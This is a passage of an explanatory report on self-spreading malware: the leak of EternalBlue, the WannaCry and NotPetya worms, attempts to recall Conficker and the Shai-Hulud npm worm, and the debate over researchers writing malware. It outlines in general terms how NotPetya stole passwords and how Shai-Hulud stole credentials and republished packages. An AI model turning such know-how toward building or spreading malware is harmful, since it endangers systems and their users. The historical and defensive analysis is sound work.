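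## How did NotPetya and stolen attack code do worldwide damage?

EternalBlue was an exploit for Microsoft Windows that the US National Security Agency (NSA) kept secret for its own use. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it. Within eleven weeks, other people had built it into two worms: WannaCry, which disrupted hospitals across England, and NotPetya, which destroyed data at companies around the world. The NSA had no say in how others used EternalBlue after losing it, whereas Stuxnet's makers had released their worm themselves.

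### From a secret store to the public

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in an old version of the system Windows computers use to share files over a network. It let an attacker take control of a computer remotely, without anyone there opening a file. EternalBlue could not copy itself, but a worm could use it to break into each new machine.

The NSA reportedly used the exploit for five years. IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*, citing a Washington Post report, says a former official called the intelligence it brought in "unreal". Another former employee warned that if a target discovered the exploit and turned it on the United States, anyone with a foothold inside the Defense Department's network could "compromise everything".

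When the NSA learned of the theft, it reportedly warned Microsoft but not the public. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. Two days later, a US government notice, CISA's *Microsoft SMBv1 Vulnerability* (2017), urged administrators to install it. The notice did not mention that a working exploit existed or that someone had stolen it.

The Shadow Brokers published their files on 14 April. Snopes (2017) describes close to 300 megabytes of material, including ready-to-run exploits for many versions of Windows and a program called Fuzzbunch for loading them. Anyone who wanted to reuse Stuxnet's methods had to take the worm apart first, but these tools worked as they were, as stolen model weights would.

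It is unclear how the group got the files. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core* says only that the group had "somehow obtained" them. Microsoft called it theft, but an insider could also have released them.

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases the patch | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
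| 12 May | WannaCry begins to spread | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya begins to spread | 105 |

### WannaCry and the health service

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. It also searched random internet addresses for more computers to infect, much as Slammer had. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's National Audit Office.

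The WannaCry worm locked staff out of their devices at 34 of England's 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and some other services, although nobody had aimed it at the NHS. It also infected 595 family doctors' practices. Another 46 trusts reported disruption but no infection. Some of these had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution because no central advice had reached them in time. As with the Morris worm in 1988, turning off email also cut people off from instructions, so staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones.

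The NHS counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the full number was about 19,000. At least 139 patients with possible cancer had urgent referrals cancelled, and five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients, and none paid the ransom. In October 2018, the Department of Health and Social Care estimated the cost at about £92 million.

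Every infected NHS organisation had Windows computers that lacked the patch. NHS Digital, the service's national technology body, had sent alerts about it on 17 March and 28 April, but it could not force a trust to act. It had inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so their owners could have installed the patch. Only about 5 per cent of the service's equipment ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft had stopped issuing patches. Some of that equipment was built into medical scanners that only the manufacturer could update.

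### The web address that stopped it

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who writes as MalwareTech, stopped WannaCry on the day it appeared, without realizing it at first. In *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), he says he ran a copy of the worm on a test machine that afternoon. It tried to contact a long, meaningless web address that nobody had registered, so he registered it.

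This was routine for Hutchins. Malware often contacts addresses that its authors control, and he had registered several thousand of them over the previous year to count infections and warn victims. But WannaCry went on to encrypt files and spread only if it could not connect to its address. Once the address was live, new copies of the worm that reached it shut down before doing any damage.

It took Hutchins several hours to understand this. An employee who read the code told him, wrongly, that registering the address had set off the encryption. Hutchins ran the worm again and nothing happened. When he blocked the address on his test machine and reran the worm, it encrypted his files.

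Nobody outside the group that wrote WannaCry knows why it had this check. One theory is that the group wanted a kill switch in case it lost control of the worm. Hutchins thought the check was a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis. Some test systems answer every request a program makes, even to addresses that do not exist, so a reply from an unregistered address would suggest that researchers were watching. Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, doubts both explanations, because the group should have known that a researcher would soon register the address.

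Whatever its purpose, the check probably spared many hospitals. Of the 34 trusts that WannaCry locked out, 29 were in the north, the Midlands and the east of England. NHS England said this was because the worm reached those regions earlier in the day, before the address went live. Activating the address could not unlock files that the worm had already encrypted. Hutchins also warned that anyone could delete the check and release the worm again.

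### How NotPetya reached patched machines

The attackers behind NotPetya got in through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. According to the security company Pen Test Partners, they had compromised its update process, which gave them a back door into many of its customers' computers. Maersk's chief executive, Søren Skou, told investors that the software was the de facto standard for filing tax returns in Ukraine. This route did not depend on a flaw in Windows, so a company that had installed every Microsoft patch could still be infected. Installing M.E.Doc updates promptly, if anything, increased the risk.

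Once NotPetya was running on one computer, it had two ways to reach others on the same network. It could use EternalBlue on any machine without the March patch. It could also steal passwords, using a technique from Mimikatz, a program that a researcher had written in 2011 to show that Windows left users' passwords in a computer's memory. The theft worked in three steps:

1. NotPetya copied the passwords it found in the memory of the infected computer.
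2. It tried them on other computers in the network.
3. Wherever a password worked, the other computer accepted the worm as a legitimate user, whether or not it had the patch.

The Morris worm had also used passwords to get around secure software, but it had to guess them. NotPetya stole them from memory, which was more reliable, especially if the infected machine held the password of an administrator who could log in everywhere.

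Patching most of a network therefore gave much less protection than it might seem. Suppose a company had patched 99 per cent of its 45,000 computers. EternalBlue would still work on the other 450, and any one of those might hold a password that gave access to the rest.

In *No, the U.S. Government Should Not Disclose All Vulnerabilities in Its Possession*, Ledgett (2017) attributes most of NotPetya's damage to stolen passwords rather than an exploit. He had been the NSA's deputy director until that April, so he had an interest in playing down EternalBlue's role. He gives no figures, but his account fits how the worm worked.

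### A payload with no target

NotPetya was a wiper, a program that destroys data. It displayed a ransom demand, and researchers at first took it for ransomware. But it encrypted the victim's files in a way that nobody could reverse, so paying would not have recovered them.

NotPetya's payload ran regardless of whose computer it was on, whereas Stuxnet's had first checked for particular equipment. Governments later blamed Russia for NotPetya, but the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017) lists Russia and Ukraine as the two countries hit hardest, and the Russian oil company Rosneft was among the victims.

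NotPetya spread quickly inside a company's network but did not cross from one network to another or travel over the internet, according to a statement from the Danish shipping company Maersk in Offshore Energy's *Maersk*. WannaCry had no such restriction and infected far more machines. But a multinational company's internal network can cover several continents, so NotPetya's restriction was no better than Stuxnet's local-network rule at keeping the worm in one country.

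### What happened to Maersk

Maersk carries about a fifth of the world's shipping containers. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk* traces the company's infection to one computer in its Odessa office, where somebody had installed the tainted update. The worm spread from there through the company's whole network.

Accounts differ on how many machines Maersk lost. The company's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that staff had reinstalled 45,000 PCs, 4,000 servers and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to SecurityWeek's *Maersk Reinstalled 50,000 Computers After NotPetya Attack*. Deloitte, which helped with the work, gives higher numbers in *Delivering sustainable transformation*, with more than 60,000 infected PCs and a rebuild that took five weeks. Neither source explains the difference. Ten days may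 have been enough to get the business running, with the rest of the work taking longer.

The ships sailed normally, but many ports could not load or unload them. Maersk's terminal in Los Angeles, the port's largest, stayed closed from 27 June to 1 July. Employees kept track of cargo with WhatsApp, Twitter and Post-it notes, and Snabe said they handled 80 per cent of the usual volume by hand. Business was back to normal after about two weeks.

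The recovery also took luck. Smarter MSP, summarising the journalist Andy Greenberg's book *Sandworm*, says that Maersk restored its systems from a single surviving backup in Ghana. A power cut had taken the backup offline before the attack, so the worm could not reach it. Maersk then had to move the data by plane. Skou told investors that the company had lost no data, but it might have lost some without the power cut.

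Maersk's security was not unusually bad. In Reuters' *Maersk Applies New IT Security Systems After Cyber Attack* (2017), the company says that its Windows patches and antivirus updates had not protected it effectively. Maersk had a motive to say this, but the claim is plausible because NotPetya used stolen passwords. Snabe later called the company's security "average".

In August 2017, Maersk's *Interim Report Q2 2017* put the expected cost of NotPetya at $200 million to $300 million. Maersk's *2017 Annual Report* narrowed this to $250 million to $300 million, nearly all of it at the container line in the third quarter. The group's underlying profit that year was $356 million. Without the attack it would have been somewhat over $600 million, so NotPetya cut the year's profit by more than two-fifths.

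### The $10 billion estimate

The usual figure for NotPetya's total damage is $10 billion. *NotPetya Malware Attack* (Shields, 2022), a student paper that draws on Greenberg's reporting, attributes it to the White House. No breakdown of the figure appears to be public, so readers cannot tell which losses it includes or how it was calculated.

The published losses allow a rough check of the $10 billion estimate. Skou said the attack had hit about 7,000 companies. SecurityWeek names eight large victims, including Maersk, the drug maker Merck and FedEx's delivery business TNT Express, and reports that each lost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. If all eight had lost $300 million, they would account for $2.4 billion, leaving about $1.1 million for each of the other companies. That is possible because a firm that has to rebuild its computers can easily spend that much, but many of the 7,000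 may have been small Ukrainian businesses that lost far less. The total was certainly in the billions, but the $10 billion figure is best read as an informed guess.

NotPetya probably did more financial damage per machine than WannaCry. WannaCry reached over 200,000 computers, while SecurityWeek puts NotPetya's total at tens of thousands, which looks low because Maersk alone reinstalled nearly 50,000 machines. Many of NotPetya's victims lost their whole network at once and could not recover files from the infected machines even by paying the ransom.

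### Who was responsible, and was it an accident?

Ukrainian officials blamed Russia for NotPetya. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware*, the CIA concluded in January 2018 that hackers connected to the GRU had carried out the attack. The American and British governments publicly accused Russia the following month. Meyer (2018), in *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’*, notes that this was unusual and that the White House promised "international consequences". Responsibility for WannaCry was less settled in August 2017, when Ledgett wrote that some people believed it came from North Korea.

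Ukraine was clearly NotPetya's main target. The attackers spread it through a program that companies used to file Ukrainian taxes, and they struck on the eve of Ukraine's Constitution Day. Snabe thought Maersk was probably collateral damage in a state's attack on someone else.

NotPetya's damage outside Ukraine was not an accident in the way that the Morris worm's overloading of computers was. Morris tried to limit the number of copies, but his check failed. Nobody has identified a failed safeguard in NotPetya that was meant to spare foreign companies. The attackers must have known that foreign firms with offices in Ukraine also paid taxes there. They had also had more than six weeks since WannaCry to see how far a worm carrying EternalBlue could spread, and they still gave theirs a payload that destroyed data on any machine it reached. They may have wanted to punish companies for doing business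 in Ukraine, or they may not have cared what happened elsewhere, but the public evidence does not show which.

### The argument over hoarding exploits

WannaCry and NotPetya revived a dispute about whether governments should keep exploits secret. A flaw in Windows affects everyone who uses it, including the government that discovers the flaw. If an agency reports the flaw, Microsoft can fix it, but the agency loses a way to spy. If the agency keeps the flaw secret, all of those users stay exposed to anyone else who finds it or steals the exploit.

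Two days after WannaCry appeared, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued against governments hoarding software flaws. In Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, he noted that exploits had leaked from both the CIA and the NSA that year, and compared the NSA's loss to thieves stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. He wanted an international agreement requiring governments to report flaws to manufacturers instead of storing, selling or using them. Schneier on Security's *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* (2017) also holds the NSA responsible, because it had found the flaw years earlier and chosen to exploit it.

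Ledgett replied that the attackers had used flaws for which patches already existed, on networks that their owners had not kept up to date. He argued that spies and soldiers used such exploits every day to protect troops and disrupt terrorist plots, and that giving them up would lead to deaths. He added that other countries would keep theirs whatever the United States did. He revised Smith's missile comparison, saying that the software industry had built the warhead and careless customers had built the motor. WGBH (2017) reported that an executive at the security company McAfee also saw a need for stores of exploits.

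The blog emptywheel (2017) accused Ledgett of arguing against a demand to report every flaw, when his critics wanted changes to how the NSA decides which flaws to report. That is true of some critics, but Smith's proposal came close to full disclosure.

Ledgett's point about patches is partly right. WannaCry spread 59 days after the patch came out, and NHS trusts had received two warnings. Smith himself wrote that customers had to keep their systems up to date. But the delay mattered so much because the patch was so new. If the NSA did use the exploit for five years, it could have reported the flaw around 2012. Owners would then have had five years to install the fix instead of two months, and Microsoft was still patching Windows XP then. Some machines would still have gone unpatched, but probably far fewer.

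Ledgett also argued that the attackers would have found other tools if they had not had these. This is believable for NotPetya, because its attackers corrupted a software company's updates and had a second way to spread the malware that needed no exploit. It is much less believable for WannaCry, which Ledgett called poorly executed. Hutchins noted that ransomware in a public body was hardly news at the time, but he was alarmed to see hospitals across the country hit at once. EternalBlue is the most likely reason such crude ransomware could hit so many hospitals at once.

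Supporters of the existing policy also pointed out that the NSA keeps secret very few of the flaws it finds. In FedScoop's *Government not 'sitting on hundreds of zero days,' former NSA official says*, Ledgett puts the share it discloses at about 90 per cent. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites official figures of 91 and 93 per cent, and adds that the rest includes flaws that manufacturers fixed before the government had finished its review. These percentages are a poor measure of the danger. The few exploits the NSA kept included EternalBlue, and an agency has most reason to keep the exploits that work best and on the most computers, which are also the ones that do the most harm if others obtain them.

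Neither side could say how often stored exploits leak, though the argument largely depends on it. An agency that never lost one could defend keeping a few. Ledgett accepted that anyone who keeps an exploit must "adequately safeguard" it, and the NSA had failed to do that. But the NSA's reported warning to Microsoft limited the harm. Without it, the Shadow Brokers might have published EternalBlue before any patch existed.

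## Can self-spreading code be recalled once it is out?

In the best-documented attempts, nobody fully recalled a worm that had already spread widely. A recall could mean stopping the code from reaching new machines, cleaning infected machines, or withdrawing the knowledge of how to build it. Defenders have sometimes stopped the spread within hours, as Marcus Hutchins largely did with WannaCry. Cleaning takes much longer because it usually depends on many separate owners. Nobody in these cases withdrew a worm's source code after it became public.

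### Cutting Conficker off from its author

Conficker began to spread in November 2008 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. It also spread through USB sticks and shared network folders. The infected machines formed a botnet, a group of computers controlled by one operator, and checked for instructions at internet domain names that the author could register.

Zeigast's *Conficker Sinkhole* describes the contest that followed. At first the worm contacted a single domain, which was easy to block. Its creator then made it generate 500 new domain names a day from the date. But anyone with a copy of the worm could run the same calculation and learn the names in advance. Defenders registered them first and pointed them at a sinkhole, a server that recorded the addresses of infected machines and gave them no orders.

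The Conficker Working Group brought rival security companies together with ICANN, which coordinates domain names worldwide, to block the domains the Conficker worm could use to receive orders. ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* records that new versions found in February and March 2009 used domains more aggressively and could pass updates directly between infected machines. Each machine infected with one of these versions generated 50,000 domain names a day and tried 500 of them, so any name the group missed could have delivered orders to about 1 per cent of those machines that day.

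The US Department of Homeland Security commissioned a review of the effort, The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011). According to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*, the working group said its biggest success was keeping the worm's author from controlling the botnet, and that it could have done little without ICANN and the domain registries.

That success was incomplete. ICANN's chronology shows that another version became active in April 2009 on machines that were already infected, so the author had got at least one update through. From 3 May that version removed itself, but it left a program file and the direct links between machines in place. Blocking the domains also didn't stop Conficker from spreading, because a copy needed no orders to infect another computer. The blocking had to continue indefinitely, and Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker*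 reports that members were still blocking domains when the review came out.

### Cleaning the infected machines

The group considered its inability to clean infected computers its biggest failure. Millions of computers still carried the early versions in 2011, and some members doubted that a complete clean-up had ever been realistic. The worm made the job harder by blocking access to websites that could help remove it.

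Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used the sinkhole's records to measure the clean-up. Six years after defenders took over the domains, nearly a million machines were still infected. The infections seemed to be disappearing more slowly than people were replacing Windows XP computers. Several countries had set up national centres to help owners remove such malware, but these had no visible effect. About 284,000 of the infected machines also carried malware from another botnet, GameOver Zeus, according to The Register (2015).

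The newest available figure dates from about 12 years after the outbreak. *After 12 Years, Malware's puzzling Nuisance Worm Conficker Refuses To Die* reports that the antivirus company Bitdefender was still logging up to 150,000 Conficker detections a month, mainly in Brazil, India, Thailand and the Philippines. The number of detections isn't the number of infected machines, because antivirus software can detect the worm repeatedly on one computer and also counts copies that it stopped.

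Conficker's defenders had a patch, a known signature (a pattern antivirus software uses to recognise a program) and a list of infected addresses, but they had no way to make the owners of the infected computers act.

In August 2003, a worm called Blaster began spreading through a flaw in Windows. A week later, somebody tried to remove it without the computer owners' cooperation by releasing a second worm, Welchia, which used the same flaw. Welchia deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. Its author also programmed it to remove itself at the start of 2004. The plan was much like the one for HUNTER, the program that John Walker's colleagues had proposed for removing ANIMAL.

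Welchia looked for targets by sending small test messages to enormous numbers of addresses, and this traffic overloaded networks. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in desks and the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. It also broke into vulnerable machines that had never been infected with Blaster, the worm it was meant to remove. Administrators had no chance to test the patch before Welchia installed it or to choose when their machines restarted.

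### Deleting a worm from a central registry

Defenders had a better chance against Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared in September 2025, because it spread mainly through one registry, npm. The registry is the largest public store of JavaScript packages, which are pieces of code that developers build into their own programs. GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, runs npm and can delete any package from it.

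CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) and GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* describe how the worm spread:

1. A developer installed an infected package, and a script inside it ran automatically.
2. The script searched the machine for credentials, such as GitHub access tokens and keys to cloud services. It sent them to the attacker and also posted them in a public GitHub repository, or project folder.
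3. It logged in to npm as the developer, added itself to the developer's other packages and published them as new versions.

Every developer who installed one of those versions could pass the worm on in the same way. Like NotPetya, the worm relied on stolen credentials, so patching a software flaw would not have stopped it.

GitHub learned of the worm on 14 September. The company removed more than 500 packages and blocked new uploads that contained known traces of the malware. CISA also counted over 500 packages, but SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* reports 195 packages and more than 500 infected versions, which suggests that the larger figure refers to versions. GitHub said the worm could have caused "an endless stream of attacks" if the company and the packages' maintainers had not acted quickly.

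Stopping the first outbreak did not prevent a second, which began ten weeks later. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a count of 796 affected packages, which together had more than 20 million downloads a week. If the new version could neither spread nor send out what it had stolen, it destroyed files in the user's home directory. A block based on known traces of the code works only until somebody changes the code, and GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) says the second version's code was harder to detect than the first's.

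Central deletion still had a large effect. The security company Wiz tracked the outbreak by counting the public repositories in which the worm posted stolen data. Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0* found over 25,000 new repositories on the first day, 24 November. After npm deleted the infected packages, the number fell by more than 99 per cent, to between 100 and 200 a day. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* attributes more than 60 per cent of infections to two packages, so removing a few packages could stop much of the spread.

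It then stayed there for a month, which adds up to several thousand more repositories. About 5 per cent of these late infections came from companies' private copies of the registry and from files saved on their own machines. Over 90 per cent came from an infected code-editor extension in a different registry.

That registry had withdrawn version 1.0.1 of the extension on 26 November and gone back to version 1.0.0. But editors update only to a higher version number, so those with the infected version kept it. On 24 December the extension's developers published a clean version 1.1.0 at Wiz's request. Editors installed it automatically, and within five days only a handful of new repositories were appearing each day. The update did legitimately what Welchia had tried to do by breaking in, and it worked because the owners had already agreed to automatic updates from those developers.

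Many of the stolen credentials still worked after the worm was removed. By 28 December, owners or platforms had cancelled over 90 per cent of the leaked npm tokens but only about half of the leaked cloud credentials. On Christmas Day the cryptocurrency company Trust Wallet reported that thieves had taken $7 million through a malicious update to its browser extension. The company later said it had high confidence that the theft was probably related to the November outbreak. GitHub had warned that attackers could keep stolen tokens and use them to start a new campaign months later.

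Companies can also reinfect themselves. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) reports that incident responders at Sygnia had worked with victims who used their own infected packages internally. Reinstalling those packages on a rebuilt system could restart the infection.

### After the source code is public

Mirai had already shown how long published code can stay in use. It infected devices such as cameras and home routers by trying about 60 default username and password combinations, and its operators used the devices to flood websites with traffic. Restarting a device erased Mirai from its memory, but Mirai could reinfect it within minutes if the owner kept the default password.

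On 30 September 2016, one of Mirai's creators published its source code on a hacking forum. Three weeks later, a Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, a company that directs internet users to websites, and many people could not reach Twitter or Netflix. In November, a variant attacked routers through their remote-management service and cut off about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers. Another variant, Satori, exploited a flaw in Huawei routers the following year.

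Three men pleaded guilty in December 2017 to creating Mirai, but their convictions had no effect on the copies other people held. Aisuru, a botnet built on Mirai's published code, carried out some of the largest traffic attacks on record in 2025.

The source code of the Shai-Hulud worm became public in May 2026. A criminal group called TeamPCP had used the worm in several attacks that spring, including one on 11 May. Akamai reports that repositories apparently containing the code appeared the next day. According to SecurityWeek's *TeamPCP Ups the Game, Releases Shai-Hulud Worm's Source Code*, the group included detailed instructions and joined a criminal forum in offering prizes for attacks that used the worm. Publishing the code may have helped hide TeamPCP's own attacks among those of other attackers.

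GitHub deleted the repositories containing the Shai-Hulud worm's code, but other users had already copied them. Conditions for withdrawing knowledge were about as favourable as anyone could hope for, because the code first appeared on a platform whose owner wanted it gone and could delete it. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* found that one user had already offered code that would let the worm run on another operating system. Within days, someone else had published a near-copy on npm, according to SecurityWeek's *First Shai-Hulud Worm Clones Emerge*.

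The published code also made signatures less effective. Each build of the worm scrambles the program's text with a new random passphrase, so two people who build the same source code get different files, and a signature made from one may miss the other.

On 4 August 2026, a variant called ChainDrop infected 2,212 versions of 444 packages in under four hours, by StepSecurity's count. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) gives a lower figure of over 1,300 versions. It is unclear how much the source release contributed, since TeamPCP was running large attacks before it.

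ChainDrop also made cleanup riskier. Victims of credential theft normally cancel the stolen tokens at once, but Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, warned that doing this first would arm the worm's payload. Microsoft describes a narrower danger, in which the worm sometimes tried to install a program that watched a stolen GitHub token and could turn destructive if somebody cancelled the token. Either way, victims had to deal with the infected machine before they could safely cancel their tokens.

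*Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September the payload of an old version of the worm, which researchers had already documented, reappeared in four npm releases despite the registry's malware scanning. In October, *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (The Hacker News, 2026) described another infected package.

The registry cannot delete everything suspicious automatically, partly because of its size. GitHub says npm receives more than 30,000 packages a day, hundreds of them malicious, and that a person confirms each detection before the company acts. If the scanner wrongly flagged even 1 per cent of packages, automatic removal would block hundreds of legitimate ones a day. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026, and found that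 they stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. ChainDrop infected its 444 packages in about that time.

GitHub has therefore also tried to keep new releases from running or spreading so quickly. It turned off automatic installation scripts by default in version 12 of npm's installation tool. Since July 2026, its tool for proposing routine updates has waited three days before suggesting a new release. Santos-Grueiro calculated that a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases. The wait protects a developer only if somebody else finds the malware first, and it doesn't help anyone who has already installed it.

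## Should researchers create new malware at all?

Malware researchers have argued for decades about whether they should write new malicious programs. Not writing them removes the risk that they escape, and an escaped worm is very hard to recall. But some researchers want new specimens for teaching or for testing antivirus software, and a few have wanted to use self-copying code for practical tasks on ordinary computers. Much of the dispute is about whether something safer would serve the same purposes.

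### Bontchev's objections to "good" viruses

Fred Cohen, whose experimental viruses had taken over a shared computer in under an hour, believed that viruses could also be useful. In a 1991 paper quoted in Zandi's *Computer Virus* (2014), he complained that people had "not adequately considered the potential for beneficial uses". His main example was a maintenance virus, which would do routine chores for system administrators, such as deleting old files and checking for errors.

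The best-known reply is *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* (1994), by Vesselin Bontchev of the University of Hamburg's Virus Test Center. Bontchev asked members of an online forum about viruses for every reason they could think of to reject the idea of a "good" virus, and sorted their answers into twelve objections.

One objection was the lack of control. A virus writer cannot predict which computers the virus will reach, so nobody can test it on all of them beforehand. It may reach a kind of system that did not exist when it was written. Making the virus ask for permission creates a new problem. Bontchev imagined a hospital computer that has to run an urgent program for a patient but stops to ask whether a virus may infect that program, with nobody there to answer.

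Every large program has bugs, but they are also harder to fix in a virus, because its author has to find and replace every copy in circulation. And anyone who gets a copy can add destructive code that the virus will then spread. The MIT and Berkeley teams had kept their reconstructed source code for the Morris worm private to prevent similar misuse.

The objection about effectiveness is the most useful for judging a particular proposal. If a program that doesn't copy itself could do the same task, there is no reason to accept the extra risks of one that does. Bontchev applied this test to existing viruses. Cruncher compressed the program files it infected, but an ordinary compression program could do that without putting a copy of itself in every file. Another virus, by Mark Ludwig, encrypted disks to keep their contents private. It was so slow that the only practical way to use it was to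 turn off its automatic spreading, which left an ordinary encryption program.

Bontchev accepted that the design of Cohen's maintenance virus solved or eased many of the problems. The virus would enter only machines where an administrator had left a file permitting it, and a built-in rule would kill copies that did too little work. However, the virus checked only the file's name, and an attacker could easily alter the virus itself. The virus also failed the test of effectiveness, because each computer could already delete its own temporary files on a schedule.

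### Cohen's case

According to IT World Canada's *Viruses*, Cohen thought that when a task involved many separate databases, it could make sense for a program to send a copy of itself to each one, instead of having a central program send requests to them all. He wrote two bill-collection programs to illustrate the idea. This is a reasonable way to divide up work, although the owner of the databases could also install an ordinary program on each.

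In Alive's *Interview with Fred Cohen*, Cohen says maintenance viruses save labour by distributing themselves and are otherwise like any other program. He considers it unethical to claim that no benevolent viruses exist, since researchers have published examples. He also says colleagues tried to keep him from getting research grants because of his views. The web page *Are There Good Viruses?* reports that he offered $1,000 for the first clearly useful virus and had not yet paid anyone.

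The two sides partly disagreed about what "virus" means. Cohen's mathematical definition of a virus covers any sequence of symbols that reproduces itself in its environment. Bontchev pointed out that this includes a disk-copying program when it copies the disk it is stored on. Useful viruses exist under that definition, but most people use the word for something that arrives uninvited. People keep returning to the idea of useful viruses, and WeLiveSecurity's *Worms and leeches* (2008) describes the usual reaction of antivirus researchers as distaste.

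### When Bontchev would accept self-copying code

Bontchev did not reject all self-copying programs. He proposed a system in which a program could spread only to machines whose owners had asked for it:

1. A company releases the program and announces it with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce.
2. An administrator who wants the program posts a signed invitation, naming the program and the machine.
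3. The program contacts that machine, and each checks the other's signature before anything is installed.

The program would also have to leave other programs alone, use few resources and accept signed commands to update or shut down. Even then, it would need a task that self-copying code does better than other software. Bontchev thought there were few such tasks.

Bontchev's best example was antivirus software for a company with thousands of PCs. When a PC logged in to the network, the software would check which version the PC had and offer to copy over a newer one. Users could refuse, but then they couldn't use the network. Most people would call this a software update, and Bontchev advised against calling it a virus.

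Later attacks exposed a weakness in Bontchev's scheme. A signature shows whose key approved a program, so it doesn't protect users if an attacker has stolen the key or taken over the supplier's release process. Bontchev thought his scheme was no more likely to deliver malicious code than Microsoft's word processor was, but NotPetya's attackers got in through an accounting program's updates, and Shai-Hulud published infected packages under their real developers' accounts.

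### The Calgary course

In 2003 the University of Calgary in Canada announced an undergraduate course in which students would write viruses, worms and Trojan horses (malicious programs disguised as useful ones). The programs were meant to stay in the laboratory, so the argument was now about whether students would learn enough from writing them to justify the risk.

Virus Bulletin's *School without thought* (2003) quotes John Aycock, the professor in charge of a university course on viruses, who believed that a professional who wants to stop viruses should be able to write one. The university promoted the course as a way for students to put themselves in the minds of criminals.

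The antivirus industry was hostile to the course. Graham Cluley of the security company Sophos told Times Higher Education that everyone in the field thought it "an appalling idea". He said that 80,000 viruses already existed, and that none of his employees who had stopped malicious code had ever needed to write a new virus. Virus Bulletin, a trade publication, questioned what students would learn in the ethics part of the course, and members of the industry signed a public letter of concern. Bontchev had already warned that virus writers used legitimate research as an excuse for their own work, and a university course could give them another excuse.

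Cluley's experience shows that people can fight viruses without having written any, but it doesn't show that writing one teaches nothing. Scott Cruzen, a reader whose reply Virus Bulletin published, agreed that writing a virus was unnecessary but thought it was probably the easiest way to learn. He added that most antivirus software only reacted to viruses that somebody had already found. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence on whether students who wrote viruses became better defenders than students who took existing ones apart.

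The figure of 80,000 viruses partly supports both sides. One more would hardly change the total, but scanners could recognise many of the existing viruses. They would have no signature for a student's new virus, so it might spread further if it got out. Calgary promised precautions, including laboratories with no internet connection, and refused to drop the course.

### Who is allowed to have specimens

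The antivirus profession's written rules deal more with sharing malware than with creating it. The code of conduct of EICAR, founded as the European Institute for Computer Anti-Virus Research, forbids members to publish information suited to developing malware or to give it to third parties (EICAR, 2022). Members may still exchange it with people and institutions that research malware responsibly or work to combat it. AVAR's *Rules And Guidelines*, for antivirus researchers in Asia, covers creation too, and allows it when it is strictly for research and analysis.

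Such exceptions depend on the good judgement of the person applying them. Bontchev's old laboratory, the Virus Test Center, set more precise rules in its *VTC Code of Conduct* (2001). Staff could give a specimen only to an expert who made a convincing case for needing that specific code to protect others, and only with positive evidence that the expert was trustworthy. Staff could question virus authors but never work with them.

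CARO, the Computer Antivirus Research Organization, relied on personal acquaintance to choose its members. It began in December 1990 with fewer than ten members and had nearly 30 by 1994, when Skulason, one of its founders, described how it worked in *CARO* (Skulason, 1994). Members voted on each candidate, and any member could veto one. Even without a veto, a candidate could fail if too many members abstained, which often happened when few of them knew the person. Members joined as individuals, so a company could not appoint a replacement when a member left for another job.

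CARO members exchanged viruses when they met, often by connecting their laptops in a small local network. Most kept their own collections, and there was no common one. A thief could not take everything from one place, but many collections had to be protected. Skulason conceded that there might be "a grain of truth" in complaints that the group was elitist. This kind of vetting is practical for 30 people who know one another, but would be much harder for an industry of thousands. CARO still brings researchers together, and IKARUS's *CARO Workshop 2026* announced a meeting in Innsbruck that February.

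CARO also rejected known virus writers without considering their applications. Read literally, that rule would have excluded a Calgary student who had written a virus for coursework, though CARO probably meant it for people who spread viruses.

### The argument over test specimens

Companies that test antivirus software have a practical reason to create malware. Many products are supposed to stop malware that nobody has seen before, and a tester who writes new malware can be sure that no product has a signature for it.

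*Issues Involved in the "Creation" of Samples for Testing* (2016), from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), presents this dispute as a debate. AMTSO adopted the text in October 2009. It says that the arguments for creating malware are not necessarily its own, but that it never supports releasing malware to the public.

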